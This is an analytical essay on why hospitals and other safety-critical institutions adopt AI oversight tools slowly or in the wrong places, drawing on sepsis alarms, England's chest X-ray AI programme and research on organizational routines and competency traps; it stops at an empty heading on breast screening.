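# Why safety-critical institutions may adopt AI oversight tools slowly or in the wrong places

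## What AI oversight tools are and what it takes to adopt one

An AI oversight tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to monitor a process for danger or error, or to advise the person deciding what to do. Safety-critical institutions, whose errors can kill or injure people, have the most obvious use for such tools. These institutions include hospitals, safety regulators and militaries, and they have adopted the tools unevenly. Some useful tools take years to be adopted, some weak ones spread quickly, and many run every day at a point in the work where they change very little. Research on organizations offers several explanations, including the influence of organizational routines (the repeated patterns of action through which an organization does its regular work) and the difficulty of learning from failures that rarely happen. Testing these explanations requires a clear idea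 of what the tools do and what counts as adopting one.

### What the tools do

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. A sepsis alarm reads the electronic health records of patients on a ward and alerts staff when someone's pulse, temperature and laboratory results suggest that sepsis is developing. Hospitals had cruder versions before machine learning. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States, describes one that followed a fixed rule, showing a pop-up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Its replacement, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, uses machine learning to identify patients at risk.

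In aviation, radar and the position signals that aircraft broadcast record where each aircraft flew. Software can search a very large number of these tracks for near-collisions by measuring how close each pair of aircraft came, and it can find those that no pilot or controller reported. A safety analyst then uses the results to look for routes or procedures that need changing before they lead to a fatal accident.

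A military commander's staff officers gather information and prepare the commander's decisions. They may use a system that merges reports from drones, satellites and intercepted signals, suggests what each detected object is, and ranks possible targets or plans. The commander still decides, at least formally.

The sepsis alarm and the flight-track software are monitoring tools. They run without being asked a question, and for most patients and flights they should produce no output. The staff system is a decision-support tool, which offers an answer to someone who already has a choice to make. People start to ignore monitoring tools after repeated interruptions. With decision support, they either don't open the tool or agree with it too readily. The two categories overlap. TREWS, for example, both detects sepsis and helps staff manage the treatment.

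Some tools monitor other AI systems instead of people, patients or aircraft. One might read the log of an AI agent's actions and flag dangerous ones; another might track whether a sepsis alarm's predictions still match what happens to patients. The need for these tools grows with automation. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes in an issue brief that many AI tools change the clinician's role from making decisions to supervising automated ones. It compares this with the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots began to miss warnings, trust the equipment too much and lose their manual skills, until research, redesign and training gave aviation ways to limit those errors. A tool that checks other AI can help an overloaded supervisor, but the institution then has a second system to adopt. Somebody has to buy it, read its warnings and have the authority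 to switch the other system off.

### Five stages of adoption

Adopting an AI oversight tool takes more than buying one, though purchases are often treated as adoption because they are easy to see and count. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector to separate an organization's choice to procure and deploy a tool from a decision-maker's choice to consult it consistently. Reliance, the rate at which people replace their first judgment with the tool's recommendation, comes after both. For safety work, procurement and deployment also need to be separated, since a tool can be bought and never used. Installation needs to be separated from upkeep, since a tool that was accurate when installed may not stay accurate.

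| Stage | What it takes | What one would count |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | The institution signs a contract or builds the tool | Contracts, money |
| Switched on | The tool runs on live cases | Wards, sites or hours covered |
| Read | Staff look at its output | Share of alerts opened |
| Acted on | Staff do something different because of it | Treatments started, routes changed |
| Kept accurate | Someone goes on measuring its errors and correcting them | Error rates now against error rates at purchase |

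Whether a tool counts as adopted depends on which row is used. In June 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, announced a fund to speed up the use of AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* reports that the fund has invested £21 million, a figure that measures only the first stage. At the 285-bed hospital, TREWS had been running in the emergency department for 11 months when the interview study began, but for only 6 months on the medical and surgical units, including intensive care. For about five months, then, it was in use in the emergency department but not on those units.

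A tool can fail at the reading stage without anyone deciding against it. The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the widely used Epic health-record software and was running in health systems around the world in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts that year. That system had completed the first two stages of adoption but only about an eighth of the third. The figure is rough, since a nurse can see an alert and walk to the bedside without clicking on anything. The article attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's own errors.

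The best evidence for the next stage comes from TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. Staff chose which alerts to answer, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the patients who got a quick response and those who didn't. Any benefit still depended on staff responding, because an alert cannot treat a patient.

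The success rates of these stages multiply. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of the sepsis cases that staff would otherwise find too late, and staff read 13% of its alerts, true and false alike. The alarm can then help with at most 0.80 × 0.13, or about 10%, of those cases. A better model that detects 95% would raise that maximum to about 12%, while getting staff to read half the alerts from the old model would raise it to 40%. This is why a more accurate product can leave a ward about as safe as before, though clinicians will do better than these figures if they can tell at a glance which alerts deserve attention.

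The last stage continues for as long as the tool is in use. Patients change, laboratories replace equipment, and doctors fill in the record differently, so a model fitted to the old pattern becomes less accurate. AHRQ advises hospitals to monitor how a tool performs in practice and compare that with the vendor's figures. It also advises them to add categories for AI to their incident reports, because existing safety systems may not pick up the tool's errors. This work takes staff time every year and produces no visible result, so an institution can skip it for a long time before anyone notices.

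### Too late, too early, in the wrong place

An institution adopts an oversight tool too late when a workable one exists but nobody acts on a danger that the institution knows about or could see in data it already holds, which leaves an unmanaged risk. While a tool's errors are still unknown, though, a delay may be protective, meaning that it prevents more harm than it allows. Adopting too early, or premature automation, means that people come to rely on a tool before anyone knows its errors or has a way to catch them.

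Adoption is misplaced when an institution uses a tool at a task or step where it does little to reduce the main risk. This could continue for decades. The Epic sepsis model shows how it can happen. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but the figure fell to 63% when it was restricted to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a lab test for infection in the blood. The model had learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. Even an accurate warning comes at the wrong step if the doctor is already worried.

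A hospital can adopt some AI tools too quickly and others too slowly, so patients can't judge its use of AI by its overall speed of adoption. In the same year, it may rely on a sepsis alarm that nobody has tested on its own patients, receive most of the alarm's correct warnings after doctors have started to act, and leave chest X-rays waiting for a reader while software that could identify the urgent ones is still awaiting procurement.

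### What current AI can do, and what a test leaves open

Weak technology no longer explains much of the delay, at least in diagnosis. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, and announced it the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Earlier medical AI typically took in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once and returned a diagnosis. MAI-DxO works in steps, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). A simulated panel of clinical experts decides what to ask about the patient's history, picks the first tests, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in, ordering more tests if needed.

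Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money still scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported, also in *Science*, that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model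 did better than doctors* (2026) describes one such case, in which the model scanned the patient's records and correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's condition.

A hospital director cannot predict from these numbers what would happen on the wards. The journal chose its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and every patient in them turns out to be ill, so they cannot show how often the system would find disease in healthy people. That may be the error that matters most in a working hospital, because most people any tool examines do not have the condition in question. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would send such patients to specialists.

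Information is also easier to get in a simulation, where the system asks for a fact and receives it. On a ward, patients forget things, scanners have queues, and staff may enter a blood pressure two hours late. Microsoft's design does address one old objection, that multiple-choice examinations supply the facts already sorted. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, remarked that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Having to ask for each fact is much closer to medicine, but it still differs from relying on a record that busy people fill in, which is where the Epic model's score performed poorly.

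In the benchmark, the system's diagnosis is the final answer, and the 47-point gap on the hard cases compares AI alone with physicians alone. In a hospital, the AI's opinion would instead appear on a screen for a physician, who may or may not look at it. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees called AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider."

Direct evidence on patients is scarcer than evidence on accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of sepsis warning systems, only three of which measured clinical outcomes in real use. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without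 it, a worthwhile gain that hospitals can use in their planning. For MAI-DxO, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it won't yet show what physicians do with the system's advice.

### Why these institutions are not ordinary firms

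Ordinary firms get frequent, inexpensive feedback on their tools. An online shop, for example, can show two versions of a page to thousands of customers and know by evening which one sells more. Safety-critical institutions mostly have to judge their tools by something other than the disasters those tools are meant to prevent. A regulator can't compare two ways of preventing midair collisions by counting collisions, because they are too rare and waiting for them would do too much harm. A military that wants to know how its staff system would perform in a major war has the same problem.

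They also have to answer for each decision in a way that a shop does not. A doctor may be taken to court for overruling a correct alarm or for following a wrong one. Yu and Talwalkar found that the legal, professional or political consequences for the individual affect whether people consult AI at all. A researcher in public health and welfare told them that a person's mistake comes with justifications, but "If the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain." A defense lawyer complained that lawyers can cross-examine an expert witness but not a software score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such worries can lead people to ignore a good tool, or lead an institution to buy a poor one so that it can cite it in its defense later.

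Professional licensing can also slow adoption. The law reserves certain acts, such as signing off a diagnosis, for people with a particular qualification, and software has no license. So a radiologist often has to read a scan even when a tool reads it too, and the tool saves no time unless the rules about who must read scans change. Those rules exist for good reasons, but they also protect the professions that help write them.

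Competition does little to weed out safety-critical institutions that are slow to adopt good tools. A retailer that keeps bad software loses customers to one with better software. But emergency patients rarely choose a hospital by its sepsis alarm, so a hospital can use a poor alarm, or go without a good one, for ten years and still fill its beds. A country usually has only one aviation regulator, and an army may go decades without facing an opponent that exposes its weaknesses. The contrast with ordinary firms is not absolute, since some of them, such as chemical plants, face similar conditions, and some hospitals do compete for patients.

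## How a tool becomes part of daily work: organizational routines

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm already has a routine for dealing with infection. A nurse takes each patient's temperature every few hours, notices a fever and tells a doctor. The doctor orders a blood culture and perhaps an antibiotic, the laboratory phones the doctor with the result, and the pharmacy sends the drug. Nobody plans this anew for each patient, because everyone knows their own part and roughly when it comes. The alarm needs a place in this routine, or staff will have no set time to read it and no set response to it.

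### What a routine is

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter put such chains at the center of their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Nelson and Winter thought firms mostly keep doing what they did before, whereas economic theory at the time mostly treated a firm as if it always picked the best available action. They used "routine" for any regular and predictable pattern in a firm's behavior, from how it fills an order to how it decides what to research. They compared routines to genes because both persist and carry information forward.

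In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland define a routine as a recognizable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions that involves several people. They distinguish the routine as people describe it (its "ostensive" aspect) from the routine as people perform it (its "performative" aspect). For example, hospital staff may say that on their ward they take blood cultures before giving antibiotics, but one night the cultures are delayed, the patient is getting worse, and the doctor gives the antibiotic first. The description guides what people do, but if enough doctors depart from it for long enough, the description changes too.

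People who buy a tool usually rely on a written description of the routine it will fit into. For example, a hospital's flowchart might show a nurse opening an alert and informing the doctor. But on the ward, the nurse has eight patients, the doctor is in another building, and they usually save all but the most urgent questions for the evening round, so an alert that fits the flowchart may wait five hours.

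A routine also differs from a habit, which belongs to one person. A nurse who always checks the left arm first can drop that habit without asking anyone. A routine is also different from a written procedure, since a hospital may issue a sepsis protocol that nobody follows, while a ward may run smoothly on a routine that nobody has written down. In *Designing Routines* (2008), Pentland and Feldman warn against designing software or checklists and hoping that the intended pattern of action will follow.

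### What routines supply, and what an alarm needs

Routines let people coordinate without much discussion. A pharmacist doesn't need to know why a doctor wants an antibiotic, only that the order has arrived in the usual form. This saves a lot of time, but it also means a change at one step can cause trouble for people at another step who had no say in it.

Nelson and Winter also thought of routines as an organization's memory. Much of what hospital staff know about treating sepsis isn't written in any manual. They keep that knowledge by using it, somewhat as people keep up a foreign language by speaking it. Staff have no such memory for a new tool, and they may never develop one for a response they need only twice a year unless they practice it.

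Their third idea, the routine as a truce, is the least obvious and probably the most useful here. Groups in an organization want different things. Doctors want control over treatment, nurses want doctors to listen to them, and managers want free beds. Over the years they settle into a division of work that none of them would have designed but all can accept. A change that looks purely technical can reopen the conflict. For example, software that prompts a nurse to tell a doctor about a missed diagnosis changes who may correct whom, however accurate the software is.

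Suppose an alarm correctly flags a patient in the emergency department ten minutes before the shift changes, and the warning goes to a shared screen. The night nurse may leave it for the day nurse, who may assume it has been dealt with, and the doctor may not look at that screen. Nobody has refused to use the tool, yet the patient gets the same care as without it. For the alert to make a difference, one person has to be responsible for receiving it and know what to do next. If that person doesn't act within a set time, somebody else has to take over.

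### Sixteen hospitals and a new heart operation

Institutions usually buy a tool and change their routines at the same time, so it is hard to tell which is causing a delay. *Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001) comes close to separating the two. It followed 16 hospitals that were adopting a minimally invasive form of heart surgery. In the conventional operation, the surgeon clamps the aorta, the body's main artery. The new method replaced the clamp with a balloon threaded into the aorta, which the surgeon could neither see nor feel, so other people in the room had to read the monitors and speak up. The technology involved no AI, but it put the operating team in much the same position as a ward with an AI oversight tool, where a senior doctor may have to change course because of something a junior colleague has read on a screen.

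All 16 hospitals had acquired the technology, and all had first-rate cardiac surgery departments. Their teams received the same three-day training, according to HospiMedica's *Teamwork Helps Surgeons Learn Procedures Faster* (2001), which covers a companion study. So a late purchase or a lack of basic training can't explain why some hospitals succeeded and others didn't. The researchers conducted 165 interviews over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals by an index of success based on clinical data from all 669 of the new operations the hospitals performed in their first six months.

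*Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000), an earlier paper from the project, identified the precise routines of conventional surgery as a barrier, because the teams had to relearn how to work together. The 2001 paper describes how they did this. A surgeon selected and motivated the members. The whole team rehearsed without a patient, then operated, and afterwards reviewed the cases and data together before trying again.

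The researchers compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful. During the early operations, psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will be punished for a well-meant remark, was present at all seven successful hospitals but only two of the others. Surgeons actively coached their teams at all seven successful hospitals and one of the others. At six of the successful hospitals, team members recalled the surgeon saying that he needed to hear from them.

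The hospitals' size, resources, academic status, record of innovation and support from senior management were not associated with success. Keeping the same people on the team did not seem to help either, though the researchers had expected it to. In a 2002 interview in Cath Lab Digest, *Shortening the Team Learning Curve*, Amy Edmondson added that a surgeon's status within the hospital made no difference, and that one of the best sites was a rural community hospital. She also said that groups are "almost hard-wired not to learn" because they become so good at what they already do. This resembles, on a small scale, what organization theorists call structural inertia. She saw little sign that nurses or technicians could bring about change when the surgeon did not lead it.

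The sample was too small for statistical tests, and Edmondson and colleagues call their ideas speculative. Since every department was strong, the study cannot show whether money or management support matters at a hospital that is short of both. The researchers also judged psychological safety from interviews, and a team whose first operations went well may remember its surgeon as a better listener than he was. Even so, the hospitals had the same equipment and training but got very different amounts of use out of them.

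### Sepsis Watch: a nurse carries the alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina planned for this problem when it built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020). Emergency doctors were already ignoring many alerts, so the hospital did not add another to their screens. It assigned nurses on the rapid response team, who ordinarily go to deteriorating patients around the hospital, to monitor the model.

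The model continually updates each patient's risk of sepsis, and a rapid response nurse monitors a dashboard that shows each patient as a card colored by risk level. When a card shows high risk, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician to discuss the case. The physician then decides whether to treat it as sepsis. If so, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and tracks whether blood cultures, antibiotics and other steps happen within the hours allowed by the treatment standard. Specific people are therefore responsible for receiving each alert, responding to it and checking that treatment happens on time.

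Much of the difficulty turned out to lie in the phone call, which takes up one arrow on a flowchart. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), their study of the project, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe nurses calling doctors about patients the doctors had seen and the nurses had not. This ran against the usual order of authority, and some doctors did not welcome it. The model gave no reasons for its scores, so a nurse who expected the doctor to ask for one had to search the patient's chart before calling. Nurses learned when to call and how to word a warning so that it didn't sound like an accusation. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the tool had disrupted the existing way of working and the nurses were restoring it. Hardly anyone had planned for this work, and the hospital could easily overlook it.

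Neither account is a controlled test of whether fewer patients died. Duke also had its own data scientists and a team of experienced nurses. A hospital that bought the same model but sent its output to a pop-up window would lack the part of the system that gets a doctor to respond.

### Chest X-rays in England

The evidence from England's £21 million chest-imaging fund is more about the stages before daily use. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) examined the fund's first phase in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The fund worked through 12 regional imaging networks and covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals. The team interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents across ten of the networks.

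The plan was to agree contracts by November 2023 and begin using the tools in December. The researchers followed three networks in depth, and the dates from those networks show which stages took up the time.

| Network | Contract signed | First use in clinics | Contract late by | First use late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Second | May 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months | 7 months |
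| Third | September 2024 | January 2025 | 10 months | 13 months |

The three networks started a combined 29 months late, and 20 of those months passed before contracts were signed. Three networks are a small sample, but the wider programme was also slow. In June 2025, about a year and a half after contracting was due to finish, 43 trusts were using the tools and 23 were not.

Each network received between four and nine bids. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some bids included so much technical material that it was easy to miss what mattered. Losing suppliers then objected in every network, with responses ranging from requests for feedback to allegations of bias and legal challenges. The networks could choose a product but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, which added several more weeks.

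Installation was the next step, and engineers often had to repeat the same work at each trust because trusts used different systems for storing scans and managing reports. One network avoided this by standardizing its systems beforehand. Another decided to standardize as part of the programme, which may well help with the next tool but delayed this one. Trusts also had their own safety and data-protection forms, many could not or would not process anyone else's, and some approval committees met infrequently. The staff doing this work also had patients to care for during the winter.

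The programme has since caught up. By July 2026 the tools were running in 64 trusts and supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG based on an interview with the NHS England official in charge. Reports on abnormal X-rays took about four days instead of eight. In June 2026 the government promised another £20 million to bring the tools to every trust by 2029 (Department of Health and Social Care, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026).

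The evaluators' later results are more mixed. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), three of them report that, where they could measure it, the software moved about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer up the queue. Readers were also more likely to report suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. But the number of people called for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, for no clear reason. Overall, costs fell and health improved, though only negligibly. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. Many trusts were badly equipped to measure the tools' effects, and NHS England apparently did not consider this when choosing which sites to fund. A faster report is only one step toward treatment, and LungIMPACT, a randomized trial, found no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to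 cancer diagnosis, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*.

### Which delays came from routines

Under Nelson and Winter's broad definition, a hospital's purchasing process and its calendar of committee meetings are both routines. A definition this broad would explain every delay, so it isn't much help in understanding a particular one. A narrower test is whether people could have shortened the delay by changing who does what and when, with the same money, staff and software.

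Most of the English delay fails that test. Rearranging radiologists' work would not have stopped unsuccessful suppliers from going to lawyers. Hospitals also needed engineers to deal with incompatible imaging systems and more staff for overstretched departments. Some trusts put clinicians or IT staff in charge of the project on top of their normal jobs, and the evaluators found that this sometimes delayed the start. *Explaining the Slow Adoption of AI Innovations in Health Care* (Apell, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces slow uptake at one of Sweden's largest hospitals mainly to a lack of resources and an undeveloped market for the tools. The study relied on 14 expert interviews, and experts who think about innovation systems may be more likely to notice a missing market than an awkward phone call between a nurse and a doctor.

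Local approval is the clearest example of a delay caused by routines. At one English trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting and reviewed the hazard documents there instead of waiting for the usual process. Approval came faster, without new staff or purchases.

The effects of shortages and routines are hard to separate, because changing a routine takes spare time. A full rehearsal takes an entire surgical team away from patients for hours. A department that skips the rehearsal because it can't release the staff may look attached to its old ways.

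Routines seem to matter more once a tool is running. The English programme largely avoided disrupting them by not changing how staff read scans. Software could reorder the queue, but staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and their judgment took precedence. This protects against relying on the AI too early and requires very little of anyone. It may be one reason most staff liked the tools, a finding that surprised the evaluators. But in interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, about similar X-ray software in the NHS, staff said that some colleagues had become more engaged while others refused to interact with the software.

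Abaspur, Guse and Sunyaev (2026), in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On Organizational Routines In Healthcare*, followed the radiology department of a German university hospital over time and found that AI increased the variation in how staff performed their routines, which radiologists then had to resolve as they worked. Suppose the software marks a spot that three radiologists had each dismissed. One might look again, another might ask a colleague and a third might order a further scan, where previously all three would have signed the report. Such variation could help a department discover a better way to use the tool, but it could also make a patient's care depend on who is on duty. A study of one department can't show which is more common, and a hospital that counts only how many scans the AI has processed would not notice either.

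The small health gains in England may partly reflect how little the programme changed. A tool that barely changes anyone's work meets little resistance, but it also has few ways to affect what happens to the patient. Limited capacity elsewhere in the hospital is another likely reason. The evaluators saw better results at trusts without serious shortages of CT scanning, often the next test after a suspicious X-ray. Where the CT queue is long, a patient whose X-ray the software prioritised may get a quick report and then wait for the scan.

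## Competency traps: how practice with an older method keeps a better one out

Because the English chest X-ray programme changed so little, it also gave staff little practice at working in any other way. Most methods work badly at first, so when people compare a method they have used for ten years with one they have used for ten days, part of the difference they see comes from how much they have practised each one.

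*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a competency trap, in which an organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and gains more experience with it. The organization then has too little experience with a better procedure to make it worth using.

The trap arises because organizations learn which procedure to use at the same time as they learn how to use it well. Suppose a ward has worked for years with a simple rule-based sepsis alarm. The nurses know which alerts they can ignore and whom to phone about the rest. The hospital then installs a better alarm. In the first weeks, nurses misread the new scores and doctors get calls they don't understand, so the ward catches fewer cases than before. The staff conclude that the old alarm works better and go back to it. They then get a little better with the old alarm each month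 and forget what they learned about the new one, so the new alarm will be at an even greater disadvantage if the hospital tries it again next year.

The staff on this ward have read the numbers correctly. The old alarm did work better in that month, with those nurses. Levinthal and March (1993) argue more generally in *The Myopia of Learning* that skill with current methods often reduces both the incentive to adopt new technologies and the competence to use them.

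Manufacturing has the best measurements of how much practice matters. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and the Second World War, where the labor cost per airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The results roughly fit the formula Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a), where C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the labor cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the labor cost per airframe by about 20%. Learning rates vary widely between industries and products, so a hospital can't use this figure for its own planning.

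Levitt and March thought that some organizations avoid the trap. If the new procedure is much better, the old one probably won't last. The risk is greater when the improvement is modest and the new procedure takes a long time to learn.

### Other reasons for keeping an old method

A ward may also keep an old alarm because managers paid a lot for it, although that money is gone whichever alarm they use. A new manager who had no part in the purchase could end this sunk-cost reasoning. In a competency trap, even a new manager would keep the old alarm, because it does better on the current figures.

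Staff who fear for their jobs resist a tool because they expect it to work. A guarantee against layoffs might persuade them to accept it, but it would not help a ward that catches fewer cases whenever it tries the new alarm because its staff have more practice with the old method. Such a competency trap can also occur without bad luck, unlike the hot stove effect, in which a bad early experience stops further trials.

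A competency trap is hard to distinguish from a correct judgment that switching isn't worthwhile. Results get worse while staff learn a new method, and in a hospital this means they catch some patients' illnesses late. An organization is trapped only if the better method's later gains would outweigh these early losses in the time available. A ward that will close in six months, for example, shouldn't use five of them to learn a new alarm.

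### A worked example

In this invented case, staff using the old method catch 80% of dangers and have no room left to improve. After n uses of the new method, they catch this share:

0.90 − 0.30 × exp(−n/50)

Each use is a case in which a danger was present. The term exp(−n/50) shrinks from 1 toward 0, so the catch rate climbs from 60% toward 90%. It reaches 80% when exp(−n/50) equals one third, at n = 50 × ln 3, or about 55 uses.

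By then the ward has missed four or five dangers that it would have caught with the old method. Over the first N uses, staff catch a total of 0.90N − 15 × (1 − exp(−N/50)) dangers with the new method and 0.80N with the old one. The ward makes up the shortfall after about 141 uses, when the two totals are equal.

| Uses so far | Catch rate at that point | Average catch rate so far | Total caught, compared with the old method |
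|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 65% | 3 fewer |
| 55 | 80% | 72% | 4.5 fewer |
| 100 | 86% | 77% | 3 fewer |
| 141 | 88% | 80% | equal |
| 300 | 90% | 85% | 15 more |

A hospital that runs a 20-use pilot will see staff catch about 13 dangers instead of the 16 they would have caught with the old method, and it will reject the new one. A longer pilot may not help, because the average over 100 uses is 77%, and a manager who compares averages will reject the method again even though staff are catching 86% by then. The last 20 uses alone would give a better picture, with about 17 dangers caught instead of 16. But chance can easily produce a difference of one, and real results would be much less tidy than this curve.

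The time it takes to reach 141 uses depends on how common the danger is. A busy emergency department might see 141 sepsis cases in a few months. An office that watches for a type of failure that occurs three times a year would need 47 years.

The same arithmetic can justify staying with the old method. If the new method also started at 60% but could never exceed 82%, staff would need about 550 uses to make up the early losses, so many wards would be right to refuse it.

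### Why foresight isn't enough

The hospital with the 20-use pilot looks short-sighted, but a more patient one could also fall into the trap. Jerker Denrell and Gaël Le Mens concluded in *Revisiting the Competency Trap* (2020) that even a foresighted learner who explores optimally is biased against options that improve with practice.

To see how this can happen, suppose the ward in the example doesn't know whether its new tool is good or a dud. With a good tool, staff improve along the curve above. With a dud, they stay at 60%, and it takes 50 uses to be sure which one they have. The ward expects to meet 300 dangers before it next replaces its tools. Trying a dud leads to 10 extra missed dangers (50 × 0.20), while a good tool leads to 15 extra catches over the whole period. The trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a good tool is above 40%.

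Now suppose that a good tool would let staff catch 90% of dangers from the first day. They might recognize a bad tool after 20 uses, by which point the trial would have caused them to miss 4 dangers, while a good tool would let them catch 30 more. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is good is above about 12%.

Even a ward that reasons perfectly will therefore turn down many tools that take practice, including some that would have become as good as the ones it accepts. It won't discover these mistakes, because it learns nothing more about tools it doesn't use. A ward that adopts a poor tool tends to correct the mistake, because it keeps seeing the poor results.

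Each refusal still gives the ward its best expected result. But a health service with hundreds of wards can accept early losses in one ward and use what that ward learns to shorten the learning period in the others.

### What this means for "experiment more"

More experimentation can make matters worse when a tool takes practice, though consultants often recommend it to organizations that are stuck in their ways. Suppose a hospital group can try the new method on 200 dangers. If it gives 20 to each of ten wards, and the wards don't learn from one another, they will catch about 131 in total, compared with 160 under the old method, and all ten will report that the new method is worse. If one ward handles all 200, it will catch about 165.

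Levitt and March similarly argued that an organization is more likely to settle on the wrong procedure if it learns quickly which one to prefer, and less likely if it learns quickly how to use a new one. So a hospital would usually do better with fewer, longer trials and as much practice as possible away from live patients. Staff can work through old records whose outcomes are known, much as the heart surgery teams rehearsed without a patient.

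People also defend useless tools by saying "give it more time." Levitt and March observed that advocates of a policy tend to blame its failure on a lack of vigor in pursuing it. A hospital can protect itself by writing down beforehand how much improvement it expects, and by when. In the example, staff catching about 79% at the 50th use would be on course, while staff still near 60% would have good reason to stop.

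### When nobody has time to practice

A hospital can understand all of this and still lack the staff time to act on it. Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap" in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002). People under pressure to meet a target take time away from maintenance and learning. Their process gets worse, so they fall further behind and take even more time from improvement to catch up.

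Repenning and Sterman developed the idea from two improvement programmes in an American carmaker's electronic components division, using company records and 64 interviews with 56 people. The division's factories kept large stocks of half-finished parts so that a breakdown at one machine would not stop the next. Many materials managers knew that these stocks were expensive and delayed the discovery of defects. But whenever they cut the stocks, shortages immediately idled machines, and plant managers demanded the stocks back before the benefits had time to appear.

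One of the programmes eventually broke this pattern. A new manufacturing manager found that a sample product took 18 days to make, but workers were adding something to it for only about two hours, or 0.5% of that time. Between 1988 and 1995, average manufacturing time fell from about 15 days to less than one. The other programme, for product development, missed most of its goals, even though the same executive led it and it followed conventional advice on organizational change more closely.

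Repenning and Sterman attribute such differences largely to the delay between improvement work and its rewards, and to whom managers blame in the meantime. Managers who believe that workers are lazy demand more effort instead of fixing the process, and the results they see tend to confirm their belief even when it is wrong. The study covered two programmes in one company, so it can't establish how common this is, and the researchers did the interviews after both programmes had ended.

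The idea also applies to an overloaded hospital department. Suppose radiologists have just enough time to read the 100 scans that arrive each day. If they spend a tenth of that time learning a new tool, 10 scans a day go unread, and after 20 working days 200 patients are waiting. The director cancels the training because of the queue, even if the tool would have shortened it within a few months. This makes it hardest to learn time-saving tools in the departments that need them most.

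A few months of temporary staff might get such a department out of a capability trap, but extra staff won't solve a competency trap if the director still judges the tool by its average over the first 20 uses.

### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

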